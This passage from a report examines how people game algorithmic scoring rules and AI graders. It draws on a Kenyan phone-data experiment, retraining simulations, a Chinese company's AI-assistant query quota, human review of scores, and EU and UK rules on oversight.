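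The researchers first recorded what people did without any incentive. To learn how easy each behavior was to change, they then paid people to change one behavior at a time, for example with 12 shillings for every incoming call. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during the workday.

With this information, the researchers built an ordinary rule and a robust rule for each trait. The ordinary rule used whichever behaviors had best predicted the trait, while the robust rule relied less on behaviors that were easy to change. High earners sent fewer texts and made more calls, so the ordinary rule for income penalized each text and rewarded each call. The robust rule reduced the penalty per text by almost three quarters, though it added a small penalty for evening texts. It reduced the reward per call by only 13%.

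Finally, people got offers, such as one of up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed they were high earners. Some were told only this. Others also saw the formula in plain words, such as 5 shillings for every ten calls, and could try different behaviors on a calculator (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix). The table gives the typical gap, across all the traits, between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them.

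| Rule | Kept secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased the error by 23%. When disclosed, the robust rule was only 9.3% worse than the ordinary rule kept secret (standard error 4.2 percentage points). So most of the increase in error from disclosure was avoidable, at least with this simple kind of rule.

People who didn't know the rule often guessed wrong. About 61% of the estimated changes in their behavior went against what the rule rewarded, though most of these estimates were too uncertain to mean much individually. When people knew the rule, 75% of the changes went in the direction it rewarded.

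Conditions in the experiment favored secrecy, because nobody had months to study a rule or had a friend who had already seen it. Accuracy was also low. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment.

Applying the method to essays would be harder, because each rule in Kenya used at most three behaviors and nobody could fit an LLM's judgment of an essay into a calculator like that. The method also treats every response to a rule as gaming. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), points out that the method doesn't cover a student who raises a score by studying. The owner of an essay grader would have to find out how easily students can change each feature by learning, and how easily they can change it without learning anything.

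Measuring these costs by experiment is expensive, and surveys may not be a reliable substitute. The researchers estimate that a rule based on people's answers to hypothetical questions would achieve about 80% of the robust rule's improvement for income, but none of it for intelligence.

### Retraining on gamed data

Many owners combine secrecy with regular retraining, which Björkegren and colleagues called the "industry approach" in the 2020 version. Retraining can fail even when the owner learns the right answer for every person after each round. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule based on three behaviors, one of which initially predicts the right answer much better than the others. In the simulation, half the people can change their behavior ten times as easily as the rest.

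The first rule relies on the most predictive behavior, so people game that behavior and it becomes misleading. The retrained rule replaces it with another behavior, which people then game. Nobody is gaming the first behavior any more, so it looks reliable again in the newest data, and the next rule goes back to it.

| Rule | Weight on the first behavior | Squared error on the training data | Squared error once people respond |
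|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Second | −0.02 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Third | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Fourth | −0.02 | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| Robust rule | 0.29 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The retrained rule was still alternating after a thousand rounds. An owner who looked only at the training data would think every version worked well and reject the robust rule as the worst of the five.

Björkegren and colleagues chose this example to show how badly retraining can go, but retraining doesn't always fail. Keeping the old data helps a great deal. In a similar simulation in the 2020 version, a rule retrained on all past rounds had a squared error of 3,961 at first, 626 after one update and 8.4 after two. Its error then fell slowly toward the robust rule's 1.9. If each round were an exam season, the first two could still do a lot of harm.

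Pearson's template detector has a similar protection. Its list keeps old templates when new ones are added, so test takers gain little by going back to last year's template. But they can always write another one, whereas the people in the simulation had only three behaviors to change. Human raters often miss a new template, so an update based on the raters' marks may teach a grader to accept that template.

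### Asking for less

The best evidence on reducing the pressure to score well comes from a company that did not use an AI grader. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a University of Hong Kong study, examined a large Chinese medical-device company that introduced an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% of employees outside production tried it in the first month. The company then required all of these roughly 5,000 employees to send it at least 200 queries a month. Those who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. The software counted the queries but did not judge them.

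By the end of June, 59% of employees had used the assistant at least once, so the target got many people to try it. But 31% of the queries were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Usage was more than twice as high on the last workdays of the month as in the first half. In a short case study of the same company, Gong, Li and Pu add that only people with fewer than 180 queries received warnings, so those who stopped at 200 had sent more than they needed to avoid one.

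After complaints about the time this took, headquarters halved the target in July. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as binding, while others waited for confirmation. In December, 15 of the 42 branches in the main analysis were still enforcing the old target, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets in the same months. The lower target cut queries by about 29 per employee a month, or 30%, and 26 of those were repeated or off-task. Useful queries fell by fewer than three, which could be due to chance.

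Monthly sales rose by 7% among sales staff, the only employees whose individual performance the researchers could measure. This estimate comes from just over 500 people in eight branches, and the true effect could plausibly be from 1% to 13%. Branches weren't assigned to a target at random, although the two groups looked similar beforehand. The researchers also can't tell whether sales staff gained from wasting less time or from using the assistant better.

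An employer could try the same thing with an AI grader by lowering the sentiment score that agents need for a bonus. Agents who already give good service would then have less reason to say "superfast". But a requirement that is too low might not encourage anyone to improve.

The study doesn't directly test lower stakes, because the company reduced what it demanded and the study mentions no change to the fine. The earlier example of a student with ten hours suggests when lower stakes might help. Suppose the grader is very weak against padding (b = 2). A student who cares only about the score spends five hours on padding, however little the score counts toward a final grade. A student who values the quality of the essay as much as the score spends two hours on it. If the school halves the importance of the score, the second student spends only one hour on padding, and the quality of the essay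 rises from 5.7 to 6.0. So lower stakes help most where people have other reasons to work well, while people without such reasons may work less.

### When people check the scores

The usual form of human review is an appeal, which does little to reduce gaming because people appeal only when they think a score is too low. Dallas's school district asked for rescoring of answers that it thought deserved more points, and call-center agents ask managers to review calls that scored badly. Appeals therefore miss high scores that people got by using a template. To catch gaming, people have to check high scores too, as Pearson's raters now do by reading every essay.

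Checking a random sample costs less and can at least show how common gaming is. If a tenth of 10,000 essays rely on templates, people who read a random 500 would probably estimate the share at between 7% and 13%, provided they can recognize a template. A sample that small would leave most of the gamed scores in place. It might still discourage gaming if the penalties were high enough, as call-backs seem to have done at the fundraising call centers.

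Reviewers don't always correct the AI's mistakes. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people missed most of the harder errors and rejected fewer figures when rejecting one meant extra work. A manager who has to fill in a form to change a call score will probably change fewer scores too. Pannini and Benassi add that many managers have only a limited understanding of how the algorithms work, which must make it harder to know when to overrule them.

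Reviewers may also be more independent if they judge the work before seeing the AI's score. The online workers who saw an LLM's labels first often adopted them. A reviewer who has already written down a mark can't just accept the AI's, and the owner can learn from any disagreement.

Reviewers also help more when they have information that the software lacks. An instructor can compare a flagged paper with the student's earlier work, and a manager can hear that a caller was furious before the agent spoke. Reviewers who know no more than the AI can make things worse. In the hiring study by Avery and colleagues, the recruiters predicted later employment less well than the AI did, so they might have made worse choices if they had often overruled it.

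### Legal duties in the EU and Britain

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats many AI graders as high-risk, including software that employers use to select applicants or evaluate workers and software that schools use to assess learning or detect cheating during tests. The people who oversee such a system must be able to override its output, and the Act mentions the danger of relying on that output too much.

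These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but Pannini and Benassi report that the requirement for human oversight of algorithmic management will apply from December 2027. Education is on the same list of high-risk uses, so its duties will presumably start then too. A right to override a score will make little difference if managers have no time to listen to the calls.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, also limits secrecy. Björkegren and colleagues note that it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. Their experiment suggests that a system's owner can explain a simple rule without losing much accuracy, if the rule accounts for gaming.

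Britain has no law specific to AI and relies on general principles that regulators apply in each sector. Its version of the GDPR gives people some rights to challenge important decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Pannini and Benassi want stricter requirements for human oversight. They also found that British call centers often consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt AI, when it was too late for the representatives to have much say in how the scores would affect pay or discipline.
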